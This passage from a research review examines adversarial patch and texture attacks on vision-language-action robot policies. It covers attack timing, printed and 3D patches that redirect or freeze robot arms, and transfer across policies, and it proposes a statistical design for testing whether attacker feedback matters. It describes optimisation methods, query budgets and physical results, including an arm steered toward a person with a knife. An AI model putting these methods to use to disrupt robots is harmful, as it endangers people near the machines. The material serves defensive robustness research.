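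These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the task's stage. Comparing conditions at the same boundary of the same episode is fair, but the onset depends on how the policy responds to the patch and wasn't randomly assigned. The median onset is at step 10 on Goal, before the robot has done much, and at step 58 on Long. The difference between the two suites at the onset could come from the stage, the task, or the longer exposure before the onset. Measuring the effect of the stage would require switching the patch on at randomly chosen moments.

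The results also come from one family of patches, two simulated suites and two policies with the same backbone. Other attacks, such as a faint perturbation of the whole image or a patch that steers the robot towards another object, might leave the robot in quite different positions.

### How quickly a defence has to act

A defence that waits until it detects an attack has to start working before the attack does lasting harm. Wu and colleagues tested this with a recovery adapter, a small set of extra weights for the policy. They trained it on states from attacked runs so that the policy would respond to a patched image as it normally responds to the clean one. They switched the adapter on at a chosen time and left the patch in view until the end of the run. The adapter doesn't detect or remove the patch.

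The adapter was trained only on states from which the original policy succeeded without the patch and failed with it, and was tested on patches it had not seen. The table shows success rates in percent. The two variants are ordinary fine-tuning on images with patches and the adapter trained only on states from the shortest exposure.

| Method | Long, on after 1 chunk | Long, on after 5 chunks | Goal, on after 1 chunk | Goal, on after 5 chunks |
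|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Fine-tuning on patched images | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Adapter, shortest exposure only | 41.0 | 21.8 | 84.5 | 40.5 |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

The extra delay is only 1.6 seconds, but it more than halves the recovery adapter's success rate on both suites. The choice of method has a much smaller effect. Training on states from attacked runs gave no clear advantage over the simpler fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues don't claim one. Each run used just 26 episodes for Long and 28 for Goal, with three training seeds, so differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

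It is less clear why the delay reduces success so much. The paper describes the test states as recoverable by the original policy once the patch was gone. If that was true at both switch-on times, the adapter handled the later states worse even though they were still recoverable. But the number of episodes is the same at both times, so the states may have been selected only once. In that case, some of the later failures may be runs that no policy of this kind could have rescued. Reporting how often the original policy succeeded from the same states without the patch would separate the two explanations.

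Detection time is therefore part of the result in any test of a defence. A detector that needs five chunks to identify an attack may catch every one, but too late for the robot to finish its task. A slower computer or longer chunks would also delay the response, because a correction can't take effect until the next prediction.

### Moving the attack in time

A researcher can test how precisely an attacker must time a short exposure by showing the same patch for the same number of predictions, but starting a few predictions earlier or later. If the failure rate hardly changes, the attacker doesn't need to know what the robot is doing. If it drops sharply after a shift of two predictions, the attacker must start the exposure within a window of less than a second.

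Researchers can then compare the width of that window with how much the robot's timing varies. Suppose the grasp begins six seconds into a run on average, with a standard deviation of one second. A patch shown from the fifth second to the seventh would be in view at the start of the grasp in about 68% of runs, without any feedback. A longer exposure would cover more runs, but it would also be easier to notice.

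Shuffling the images of a fixed patch has no effect, because the patch looks the same at every prediction, but the researcher can change when it is on. Five altered predictions in a row should do more harm than five spread over the run. With the numbers from the one-dimensional example, five consecutive pushes produce an error of about 1.7 cm. If the pushes are five predictions apart, the error never exceeds about 0.7 cm, because the policy corrects most of each push before the next one. A grasp with a tolerance of 1 cm would fail in the first case and succeed in the second. Studies that compare schedules should therefore keep the number of altered predictions the same.

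Shuffling a replayed sequence changes the order of the perturbations but keeps every perturbation and the total exposure. If the shuffled sequence causes as many failures as the original, the order didn't matter, and one well-chosen fixed perturbation might work as well. If shuffling makes the attack fail but shifting it slightly in time doesn't, the attack depends on the order of the perturbations but not on their exact timing.

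The same idea would give the removal experiment a better control for the action errors than random directions. A researcher could take the errors that the patch caused in one episode and add them, in the same order, to the robot's actions in another episode of the same task. The errors would have realistic sizes, components and directions, but they would no longer respond to the scene. If recovery fell as far as it does with the patch, the harm wouldn't depend on the errors responding to the scene.

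The policy has to keep reading the camera during a replay test. *ANNIE* applied its attack to recorded sequences and replayed them on a real arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed a knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. The description suggests that the arm executed stored actions without responding to its camera. The trials show that the resulting movement is dangerous, but they don't show that replayed images could cause it when the policy can still correct itself.

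## Perturbations placed in the scene and seen from changing viewpoints

An attacker who prints a patch and leaves it on the table can't change its pattern during the run, so the attack is at the lowest level of feedback. The pixels the camera records still change, because the patch's apparent size, angle, lighting and visibility depend on where the camera and the arm are.

### One print, many images

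Most of the attacks so far replace the same block of pixels in every image. A patch in the scene reaches the policy through the camera:

$$x'_t = R(s_t, p).$$

Here $p$ is the print and $R$ is the process that turns the scene into an image. The print has no time index, but the state $s_t$ changes whenever the arm moves. For a square print of width $w$, at distance $r$ and tilted by an angle $\phi$ away from the camera, the share of the image it fills is roughly

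$$\left(\frac{f\,w}{r\,W}\right)^2 \cos\phi,$$

where $W$ is the image width and $f$ the focal length, both in pixels. The table applies this to a 25 cm print and a camera with a 60-degree field of view.

| Distance | Facing the camera | Tilted by 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5% | 2% |
| 50 cm | 19% | 9% |
| 25 cm | 75% | 38% |

At one metre from the camera, the print covers about as much of the image as the usual digital patch. When a wrist camera descends to 25 cm, the print covers most of the background. In images from a camera fixed to a stand, the print keeps its size and angle, and only shadows and the passing arm change how it looks.

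With a wrist camera, the robot's movements change how the pattern looks to the policy, even though the attacker learns nothing about the run. A pattern that draws the gripper closer appears larger and may have a stronger effect, but the attack can also end itself by moving the gripper away until the pattern is out of view and the policy gets clean images again.

### What a pasted patch leaves out

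Pasting a patch at a fixed image position does not test how a patch placed in the scene performs as the viewpoint changes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and put printed patches under changing viewpoints outside the scope of their work.

Rotating and warping the patch before pasting it is only a partial remedy. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes from photographs, attached patches to surfaces inside them, and rendered the result from new positions. For each patch they measured what they call the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions $\theta$ under which the attack succeeds:

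$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta : S(\theta) = 1\}.$$

They compared the predictions with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Predictions from the reconstructions were 99.3% consistent with the measured success rates, and those from pasted, warped patches were 93.5% consistent. Pasting still produced large errors in some views. When the camera was close and at a steep angle, it could predict a high success rate for a patch that almost never worked in reality.

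Those tests used image classifiers and object detectors. A robot passes through many viewing conditions in one run, so a patch that works in only a narrow range of them might affect only a few of its predictions.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in simulated manipulation. With a flat patch, the robot's failure rate fell from 100% to 67.4% when they varied the camera angle, and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With textures wrapped around the object itself, the failure rate was about 81% to 88% under the same kinds of change.

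### Fitting one pattern to many views

The usual way to make a print work from many positions is expectation over transformation. Instead of minimising the loss for one image, the optimiser minimises its average over a range of views $\tau$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}(T, \tau)\right].$$

At each update, the software renders the texture $T$ from several sampled distances and angles, calculates the gradient for each view, and averages the gradients. Changes to the texture that help the attack from one angle but weaken it from another largely cancel out.

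Robot simulators usually can't supply that gradient, because their renderers aren't differentiable. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore renders the scene with the simulator and the attacked object with a second, differentiable renderer, then combines the two images. *Tex3D* divides the rendering the same way.

The choice of views also matters. Lee and colleagues take theirs from ten-step trial runs with the current texture, so they optimise it using views of the object from positions where the attack leads the gripper. Like Ye and colleagues, they use feedback while constructing the attack, and this feedback stops before deployment.

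Distance is also a problem because a camera at 80 cm can't resolve the fine detail that fills its view at 25 cm. Lee and colleagues start with distant views, which shape the broad pattern, and move gradually to close ones. The finished texture drew the robot to the attacked object in 80.4% of runs, compared with 73.7% when they mixed all distances throughout and 67.0% when they began with close views.

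### An object that draws the gripper towards itself

The policy in these tests uses only a wrist camera. Lee and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to move a gripper to a can of tomato soup. The attacker's texture covers a nearby mustard bottle. The task is only to reach the can, which is easier than picking it up, so the results don't cover grasping or carrying.

The texture has to keep itself in view. Its main loss rewards actions that turn the gripper towards the bottle and bring it closer:

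$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pose}} = 1 - \cos\left(v_{\mathrm{grip}}, v_{\mathrm{bottle}}\right) + 0.1\,\lVert p_{\mathrm{bottle}} - p_{\mathrm{next}} \rVert.$$

Here $v_{\mathrm{grip}}$ is the gripper's heading after the action, $p_{\mathrm{next}}$ is its new position, and $v_{\mathrm{bottle}}$ is the direction from there to the bottle. The desired movement differs in every state but always leads to the same object. Like the redirection patches described earlier, the fixed texture exploits a skill the policy already has.

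An alternative texture, optimised only to make the actions wrong, made the robot miss the can in 15.2% of runs, compared with 81.8% for the texture that attracts the gripper. Lee and colleagues explain that the weaker texture disturbs the robot only until the bottle leaves the image, after which the policy recovers. This reverses the usual pattern, in which causing any error is easier than causing a specific one. With a wrist camera, steering the robot towards the attacked object may be the best way to make it fail, because steering it elsewhere can move the object out of view and end the attack.

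The bottle with the weaker texture is also the closest to an ordinary bottle in these experiments. It attracted the gripper in 0.04% of runs, so the bottle's shape and position can't explain the 80.4% rate. The failure rates are harder to interpret, because the robot missed the can in 34.4% of runs from the longest starting distances, 69 to 80 cm, even with the weaker texture.

#### Flat and three-dimensional patterns

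To test whether depth matters, Lee and colleagues used the same method to optimise a flat patch on the top of a thin block. Each setting had 500 runs, all from starting positions where the unattacked policy could succeed. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot went to the attacked object and the percentage in which it missed the can for any reason.

| Viewing angle | Flat, redirected | Flat, failed | 3D object, redirected | 3D object, failed |
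|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 79.0 |
| 20–30° | 54.8 | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.0 |
| 40–50° | 31.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 60–70° | 15.0 | 48.8 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| 70–90° | 10.6 | 44.2 | 34.2 | 56.6 |

The flat patch was almost as effective as the object when seen from straight above. At the steepest angles, the patch rarely attracted the robot but still made the robot fail in 44.2% of runs. Changing the viewpoint therefore weakened the patch's ability to steer the robot much more than its ability to make the robot fail, and a study that reports only failures could miss most of the patch's loss of effectiveness.

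#### Moving and partly hidden objects

The physical tests used a Fetch robot with a wrist camera and a textured cube or cylinder in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination of object and setting. The robot went to the attacked object in 71 of the 120 trials and failed to reach its correct target in 82.

Lee and colleagues also moved the attacked object during the run or hid 40% to 70% of it behind other objects. The published percentages are consistent with 30 trials per condition, which would mean the robot still went to the attacked object in 26 of 60 trials when the object moved and 24 of 60 when it was partly hidden. Steady dim or bright light made little difference, but an LED monitor's changing light reduced redirection to 37% in one setting and 33% in the other.

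The robot often followed the moving object, even though the object's new position was not planned in advance and nobody adjusted the texture. The robot's own camera feedback is enough to explain this, provided the texture makes the policy treat the object as its goal.

The results with hidden objects look better for the attacker than those for TRAP, where covering a quarter of a flat patch nearly stopped the attack. But a reaching policy with one learned goal is very different from a VLA that plans its actions, and a texture that surrounds an object may have more redundancy than a flat image.

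### Natural-looking patches tested from a fixed view

Xia and colleagues describe their textures as patterns for objects such as tablecloths, but their simulated tests don't cover viewpoint change. In every one, the texture occupies the same upper-left region of the image, and the camera configuration doesn't change. A real tablecloth would shift within a wrist camera's view as the arm moved, and plates would partly cover it.

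The experiment tests whether a texture chosen through trial runs still works once it can no longer be changed. An image generator proposes textures, a filter rejects the garish ones, and the software scores the rest by how they affect the policy in simulation. The score starts by rewarding shifts in the policy's attention, then adds a reward for task failure, and finally adds one for changes in the robot's path. The experiment then fixes the best of four candidates and tests it in 30 new runs per policy and suite.

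The locked textures made the robot fail in 57.9% of the episodes it had solved in the reference condition (95% interval 51.9 to 63.9), about 38 points more than the random natural textures described earlier. In a harder test on π0.5, textures chosen on five tasks caused failures in 34.7% of solved episodes on five other tasks, compared with 1.7% for random coloured noise. Textures chosen on one suite were about as effective on the other suites as on their own (37.5% and 35.7%). So the textures don't have to be chosen on the exact task they disrupt, at least while their place in the image stays the same.

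#### A picture that stops the arm

Han and colleagues took a natural-looking patch to a real robot. DURA, their method, starts from an ordinary picture, converts it into the compressed form that an image generator works with, and adds noise. The generator then removes the noise in 200 small steps. After each step, the software nudges the picture towards one that makes the policy output the attacker's action:

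$$z_{t-1} = u_{t-1} - s\,g_t.$$

Here $u_{t-1}$ is the picture after the generator's step, $g_t$ is the direction that increases the attack loss, and $s$ sets the size of the change. Before each step, the software also mixes in a little of the unattacked version, which keeps the result looking natural.

With white-box access, $g_t$ comes from the policy's gradients. Without it, the software tries many slightly different pictures and estimates $g_t$ from the actions the policy returns. The default budget is 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or about 205,000 per patch. At one prediction every 0.4 seconds, a robot would take about 23 hours to process them. The attack needs no feedback during the run, but it needs extensive access to the policy beforehand.

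The physical Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. It completed the task without the patch but froze when the printed patch entered the camera's view. It resumed when the patch was removed and froze again when the patch returned. Switching the patch in and out within one run is a good control for unrelated failures, because a robot that stalls by chance is unlikely to stop and restart each time the patch appears and disappears.

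The test on the physical arm doesn't control for the effect of adding a new object to the scene. Han and colleagues should also have inserted and removed an ordinary picture or a blank card of the same size in the same way. They ran their harmless patch in simulation, but they report no such test on the arm and don't say how many physical trials they ran.

The arm's quick recovery fits poorly with the lasting harm that Wu and colleagues measured after removing a patch. The target action may explain the difference, since a frozen arm stays close to where it was, while a misdirected arm has to move back.

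This test used a fixed camera and a printed patch, so it covers the effects of ink, lighting and perspective but not a moving viewpoint. If the person holding the patch watched the arm to decide when to use it, the timing also involved feedback, even though the pattern stayed the same.

Han and colleagues report a 79.3% failure rate for black-box patches in a "physical" setting, but those runs took place in simulation, in LIBERO. "Physical" here means that they built the patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-robot recordings, so the figure doesn't measure how often a real arm fails.

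### One patch under different objects

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, put a 25 cm square patch on the simulated table, beneath an object the robot has to handle. The simulator renders the patch with the right perspective in the images from both the scene camera and the wrist camera, and objects in front of the patch hide it. The patch stays fixed on the table while its position in the wrist image changes throughout the run.

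Liu and colleagues built the pattern using FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. They optimised the pattern to shift the network's internal values just before the action output as far as possible from their values without the pattern. They then tested the unchanged pattern on two other world action models and two VLAs, without using information from those policies' weights or runs.

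The table shows average success rates over four suites, with 400 runs per policy and condition. Liu and colleagues made two versions of the patch using different distance measures. These figures are for the first version, and the second worked about as well.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Occlusion, points | Content, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 33.3 | 27.0 |
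| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 6.8 | 50.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 12.5 | 44.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 8.8 | 38.3 |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 16.8 | 52.0 |

The patch transferred unusually well. Its content did more damage to the four unseen policies than to FastWAM, the policy it was built on, partly because a random square had already removed a third of FastWAM's successes. "Occlusion" is again an imprecise term, because a square lying under a carton hides little except bare table.

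The averages also hide a case in which optimising the patch did not help. On the Spatial suite, FastWAM completed 55% of runs with the random patch and 58% with the optimised one. On the Object suite, it completed 69% with the random patch and 10% with the optimised one. All five policies ran in the same simulated scenes, so the results show that the attack transfers between networks, but not whether it transfers to different scenes.

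#### Moving the patch to the second object

Six of the tasks require the robot to handle two movable objects in turn. Liu and colleagues moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second, without changing its content, and ran 60 episodes on each policy. The robot completed the whole task in 10 of 300 episodes with one version of the patch and 7 of 300 with the other.

The robot usually finished with the first object before failing, in 253 of 290 failed runs (87%) and 265 of 293 (90%). In the videos, most failures happened while it was handling the second object, the one on the patch. π0 was the main exception and finished with the first object in 63% and 69% of its failed runs.

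The policies had much less trouble with the first object than they should have if the pattern disrupted them whenever it appeared anywhere in an image, so its effect seems to depend on the robot working near it. This is probably because the wrist camera captures little of the patch until the arm approaches, though the experiment didn't test this by removing the patch from one camera at a time. If so, placing the patch under an object partly times the attack, since the robot brings its wrist camera to the pattern when the policy is vulnerable.

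But the order of the task makes this result more likely, because a robot that fails a two-object task for any reason will often have finished the first object. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot finished only the first object when there was no patch, or how often it finished the first object when the patch lay beneath that object.

The relocation test also omitted the random patch. Every patch tested was optimised, including four from competing attacks. With those four in the same position, the robot succeeded in 11% to 47% of runs. This spread means that a patch's content matters as well as its location, but it doesn't show how many failures an unoptimised square beneath the second object would have caused.

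A further experiment put the optimised patch at three places on the table that had nothing to do with the task. Averaging over the five policies gives an incomplete two-by-two comparison:

| Success rate | Beneath a task object | Elsewhere on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 80.9% | Not tested |
| Optimised patch | 38.4% | 72.0% to 85.4% |

The optimised patch did about as much damage away from the objects as a random patch did beneath one, so neither the pattern nor the location alone produced the full effect. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other locations because the patch was optimised only for placement beneath an object. A pattern optimised for the corner of the table might do more damage there.

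*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) concludes instead, from physical tests, that its attack is insensitive to the patch's location. That conclusion rests on three trials, all of which failed, a result that would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were only 50%. The two findings could both be true because the attacks differ, but the simulated comparison used 400 runs for each policy and location.

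### From simulation to a real robot

Physical tests are much smaller than simulated ones, and most lack the controls that make the simulated results interpretable.

| Study | Physical trials | Result | Physical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 120 over four set-ups | 71 redirected, 82 failed | No plain object |
| *Tex3D* | 100 per task | About 67% failed | Flat patches, 41% to 57% failed |
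| Ye and colleagues | 15 per patch | 8 redirected | 4 with a patch from recorded targets |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 3 | 3 failed | Unattacked runs |
| Han and colleagues | Not stated | Arm froze while the patch was in view | Same run without the patch |
| Liu and colleagues | Left to a supplement | Tasks disrupted | Left to a supplement |
| Xia and colleagues | None | | |

Lee and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much weaker an attack becomes outside simulation, because they report simulated and physical results for the same two object shapes in matching settings. On average, redirection fell from 74% in simulation to 59% in physical trials, and failure fell from 83% to 68%. With 120 physical trials, the 95% interval for redirection is about 50% to 68%, so the drop is probably not due to chance. They attribute it to lighting, shadows and print quality.

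Flat patches appear to lose more of their effect than textured objects between simulation and physical tests. In the *Tex3D* comparison, the flat patch's failure rate fell from 100% in the best simulated condition to between 41% and 51% on a Franka arm, depending on how far the object was from its expected position. Optimising the patch over many views raised the physical rate to between 50% and 57%. For textured objects, the failure rate fell from 88% to 67%. Since the physical tasks weren't copies of the simulated ones, these drops combine the effect of printing with that of changing the task.

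Another advantage of a textured object is that it hides nothing the original object didn't, so occlusion can't explain the failures it causes. In simulation, a random noise texture raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 24.1% to 31.1%, while the optimised texture raised it to 88.1%. Repainting the object in one of four plain colours added at most 9 percentage points on any suite, so the change of colour explains little of the optimised texture's effect.

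Ye and colleagues prepared their printed patch for the real camera by varying its perspective during optimisation and calibrating its colours. They measured a redirection rate of 53%, but with only 15 trials the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 75%. This range is compatible with either no drop from the simulated rate or a large one.

None of the main physical results includes an unoptimised print in the same place as a control. This is a serious gap for failure rates, because an unfamiliar square alone reduced FastWAM's successes by a third in simulation. It matters less for redirection, which rarely happens by accident. The 71 redirected trials and the 8 from Ye and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a fixed attack works than the larger number of trials in which a robot failed without being redirected.

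## Designing a test of whether attacker feedback adds anything

No published manipulation experiment seems to have run a fixed perturbation, a replayed sequence and an online attack on the same episodes. A simulator is best suited to this comparison because it can start every run from exactly the same position and freeze the robot while the attack computes. The design below is an untested proposal that uses OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO tasks, but other policies and simulators would also work.

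### Six runs from every starting position

Each episode runs six times from the same starting position:

1. **Clean.** Nothing covers the images.
2. **Random patch.** The patch has unoptimised content.
3. **Fixed perturbation.** One optimised patch stays unchanged throughout.
4. **Online attack.** The attacker computes a new patch from the current images before every prediction.
5. **Replayed sequence.** The robot sees the patches that the online attack produced in another episode of the same task, in the same order and at the same times.
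6. **Shuffled sequence.** The robot sees the patches from run 5 in random order.

The replayed patches have the same quality as the online ones because the same attack made them, but they were made in response to a different episode. The online runs can supply all the sequences. Within each task, the patches from episode 1 are replayed in episode 2, those from episode 2 in episode 3, and so on. A run in which the policy succeeds early would supply too few patches, so the simulator should continue every online run to the step limit after recording its result. Using only the runs in which the policy failed would select the patch sequences that worked as attacks.

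As a check on the software, replaying a sequence in the episode it came from should reproduce the online run exactly.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and random patch | Whether a patch is present | Occlusion, plus the patch's unfamiliar look |
| Random patch and fixed perturbation | Pixel content | Optimised content |
| Shuffled and replayed sequence | Order of the same patches | Order in time |
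| Replayed sequence and online attack | Whether the patches respond to this run | Attacker feedback |
| Fixed perturbation and online attack | One prepared patch or a new one each time | What an attacker gains in practice by adapting |

The last two rows can give different answers. With $S$ for the success rate in each condition,

$$S_{\text{fix}} - S_{\text{on}} = (S_{\text{fix}} - S_{\text{shuf}}) + (S_{\text{shuf}} - S_{\text{rep}}) + (S_{\text{rep}} - S_{\text{on}}).$$

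Suppose the robot succeeds in 48% of runs with the fixed perturbation, 60% with the shuffled sequence, 54% with the replay and 30% under the online attack. The online attack's practical gain over the fixed perturbation is 18 points, the sum of the differences between successive conditions (−12 + 6 + 24). Feedback accounts for the 24-point difference between the replay and the online attack, but the replay is a weaker attack than a patch optimised over many scenes, because a patch made for one moment works poorly at another. The comparison between the fixed perturbation and the online attack should therefore decide whether an attacker needs feedback, and the other comparisons can explain the result.

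### Keeping everything else equal

Every attacked run should use the same patch size, position and cameras, or the same bound if the attack is a faint perturbation of the whole image. Policies such as π0 start each prediction from random numbers, so the software should set these by episode and prediction number. The twelfth prediction in episode 40 then uses the same random numbers in all six runs, even though the robot may be somewhere different by then.

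The computation used to build each attack is harder to match. Each of Xu and colleagues' fixed patches takes up to 50,000 updates with 16 images each, or 800,000 gradient calculations. An online attack with 50 gradient steps per prediction needs about 1,900 calculations for a 300-step run, or 190,000 for a hundred such runs. At its maximum, the fixed patch therefore uses about four times as much computation as the online attack uses over all hundred runs, and about 420 times as much as the online attack uses in one run. It isn't obvious whether a fair test should equalise computation per run or over the whole experiment.

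I would match the totals and then double each budget on separate practice episodes until the policy's success rate stops falling. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes an online attack on world action models that tries small changes to the current image and observes the predicted actions. Raising the budget from 1 query per prediction to 32 lowered one policy's success rate from 67.8% to 60.3%, with most of the drop reached by 16 queries. A gap of that size between a fixed and an online attack could therefore come from search effort alone.

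The online attack also benefits from a simulator that pauses while it computes. The search by Li and colleagues took 2.6 seconds per prediction with the smallest budget and 28.7 seconds with the largest, although they note that their prototype also collects a lot of statistics. OpenVLA-OFT makes a prediction every 0.4 seconds. A second version of the online run should therefore delay each patch by the time it takes to compute. If the advantage disappears, feedback helps only an attacker who can stop the robot or compute much faster.

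### A worked example

Here is an invented result from 100 episodes, each run under both attacks:

| | Success under online attack | Failure under online attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under fixed perturbation | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Failure under fixed perturbation | 4 | 87 | 91 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The robot succeeded 9 times under the fixed perturbation and 5 times under the online attack, so the online attack looks 4 points stronger. Only the 12 episodes in which the outcomes differed contribute to that gap. With $b = 8$ and $c = 4$ for the two kinds of disagreement and $n = 100$, the approximate 95% interval is

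$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 4 \pm 6.7 \text{ points},$$

or roughly −3 to 11.

McNemar's exact test for paired outcomes treats the 12 disagreements as coin tosses. If the attacks were equally strong, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur with probability $p = 0.39$, so the result doesn't show that feedback helps.

It doesn't show that feedback is useless either, because the experiment was too small to tell. Although the difference isn't significant, the interval includes a gain of 10 points, which would mean that the online attack eliminates nearly every success the fixed one leaves.

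Two papers use this kind of analysis for ordinary robot policies. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) matches random seeds and starting states across versions of a robot system and combines the exact test with an interval from resampling the pairs. *Mulligan* (2026), which is about collecting training data on a robot, does the same for its physical comparisons.

### "Not needed" requires a margin

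An experiment can show that any gain from feedback is smaller than some threshold, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers have to choose this threshold before seeing the results. They could decide, for example, that a gain under 10 points would not change how they defend the robot. Feedback is then "not needed" if the upper end of the interval for $S_{\text{fix}} - S_{\text{on}}$ is below 10. If the whole interval is above zero, feedback helps. An interval from 2 to 7 meets both conditions, and an interval that meets neither is inconclusive.

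The margin and confidence level have to be chosen before the result is known, because someone who chose them afterwards could report the invented result as either a pass or a fail. With a margin of 5 points, it is inconclusive. With a margin of 10, it narrowly fails on a 95% interval, which reaches 10.7, but passes on a 90% interval, which reaches 9.7.

A margin of 10 is also meaningless in this example. The fixed perturbation left only 9 successes, so the online attack could have gained at most 9 points in these episodes.

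*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) makes a similar decision about how little a robot team needs to communicate. It compares each candidate with a reference on fresh scenarios and calculates a lower limit on the difference in success. Even if a candidate and the reference had the same outcome in all 3,000 scenarios, the candidate could still be 0.23 points worse, partly because the limit has to hold for 25 candidates at once. With one comparison and only 100 episodes, identical outcomes would still allow a gap of about 3 points.

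### Weakening both attacks

When both attacks leave almost no successes, the floor effect hides any difference between them. Success rates this low are common with full-strength patches. Wang, Xu and Li tested five patch attacks on four LIBERO suites, with 100 episodes each. Without a defence, OpenVLA completed no tasks in 13 of the 20 combinations and never more than 10%. In Jin and colleagues' foam task, π0 succeeded in 0 of 10 trials under both the fixed and the recomputed perturbation. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% interval for every result out of ten, and the interval for 0 successes extends to 28%, so the true success rates under the two perturbations could differ considerably.

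The remedy is to weaken both attacks equally until the policy succeeds in about half of its runs under the fixed perturbation. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute aimed for success rates around 50% for the same reason when comparing policies in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Experimenters have to find the right strength by trial on practice episodes. In the sweep by Li and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 97.3% of runs with a bound of 0.01, 63.0% at 0.06 and 0% at 0.20, so only the 0.06 bound would be useful here. On that scale, 0.06 is about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

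Testing three strengths would be better still, chosen so that the robot succeeds in perhaps 75%, 50% and 25% of runs under the fixed perturbation, because feedback may matter a lot for a faint perturbation and hardly at all for a strong one. A success rate near zero at full strength supports the practical claim that a fixed patch is enough at that strength, but not the broader claim that feedback adds no power to the attack.

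### How many episodes

The number of paired episodes depends mostly on how often the two attacks give different outcomes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey with a long section on evaluation, gives this formula for an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\pi_d} + 0.84\sqrt{\pi_d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

$\pi_d$ is the share of episodes with different outcomes. The 20-point column below comes from the survey's calculation, and the other two columns follow from the same formula.

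| Episodes with different outcomes | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 155 | 625 |
| 30% | 57 | 233 | 939 |
| 40% | 77 | 312 | 1,253 |
| 50% | 96 | 390 | 1,566 |

Ruling out a gain takes about as many episodes as detecting one. If outcomes differ in 30% of pairs and feedback adds nothing, a researcher needs about 236 pairs for an 80% chance that the interval ends below 10 points. For the invented example, where outcomes differ in 12% of pairs and the gap is 4 points, the formula gives 586 pairs, nearly six times as many as the experiment had.

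Pairing somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that separating success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent, unpaired trials per policy. That is about 712 runs in all, compared with 466 for 233 pairs.

#### Tasks as well as episodes

Running one episode on each of ten tasks is more informative than running ten episodes of one task, because a patch may work on one task and not another. In the main LIBERO test by Li and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 43.1% of attacked runs overall, but on 17 of the 40 tasks it succeeded in at most a quarter of them.

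If the gain from feedback varies by task, with a correlation $\rho$ between episodes of the same task, then $T$ tasks with $m$ episodes each are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent episodes. With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.1, this number can never reach 100, regardless of how many episodes the researcher runs. One LIBERO suite could therefore never provide the 233 pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap across tasks of that kind. Forty tasks with 13 episodes each would, for a total of 520 episodes and 3,120 runs over the six conditions.

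*ChunkTrust* (2026), which tests a way to vary how many predicted actions a robot executes, shows the effect in real data. Resampling its 50 tasks gives a gain of 6.8 points with an interval from 3.75 to 9.95. Resampling individual pairs gives a narrower interval, from 5.1 to 10.1, even though it covers only 1,240 of the 2,000 episodes. The other episodes could not be paired because some scenes failed to build and each method received different substitutes. Researchers should report how many pairs remained, as this study does.

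Many studies, including *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* and those by Wu and colleagues, resample episodes within each task and keep the set of tasks fixed. The resulting interval is fine for a claim about those particular tasks but usually too narrow for a claim about manipulation in general.

#### More than one patch

Thousands of episodes with a single fixed patch measure the effect of only that patch, and another run of the optimiser might produce a much better or worse one. The evaluation papers have the same problem with trained policies. *Mulligan* and the TRI team both say that their intervals cover variation between test runs but not between training runs. An attack test should use perhaps five independently optimised patches, spread evenly over the episodes, and report the result for each. Wu and colleagues tested their defence with three new patches, optimised on separate recordings.

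#### Stopping early

Checking the results after every batch and stopping once $p$ falls below 0.05 raises the rate of false positives. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test that allows continuous checking. It also accepts partial progress, such as 0.5 for a robot that grasps the carton and then drops it. Applied to this comparison, it keeps a running number $X$ that starts at 1 and changes with each pair:

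$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left(1 + \xi_n\,(r^{\text{fix}}_n - r^{\text{on}}_n)\right).$$

Each $r$ is the robot's progress under one of the two attacks, from 0 to 1, and $\xi_n$ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier pairs. If feedback adds nothing, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20. With a constant weight of 0.5, $X$ would end at about 1.6 in the invented example.

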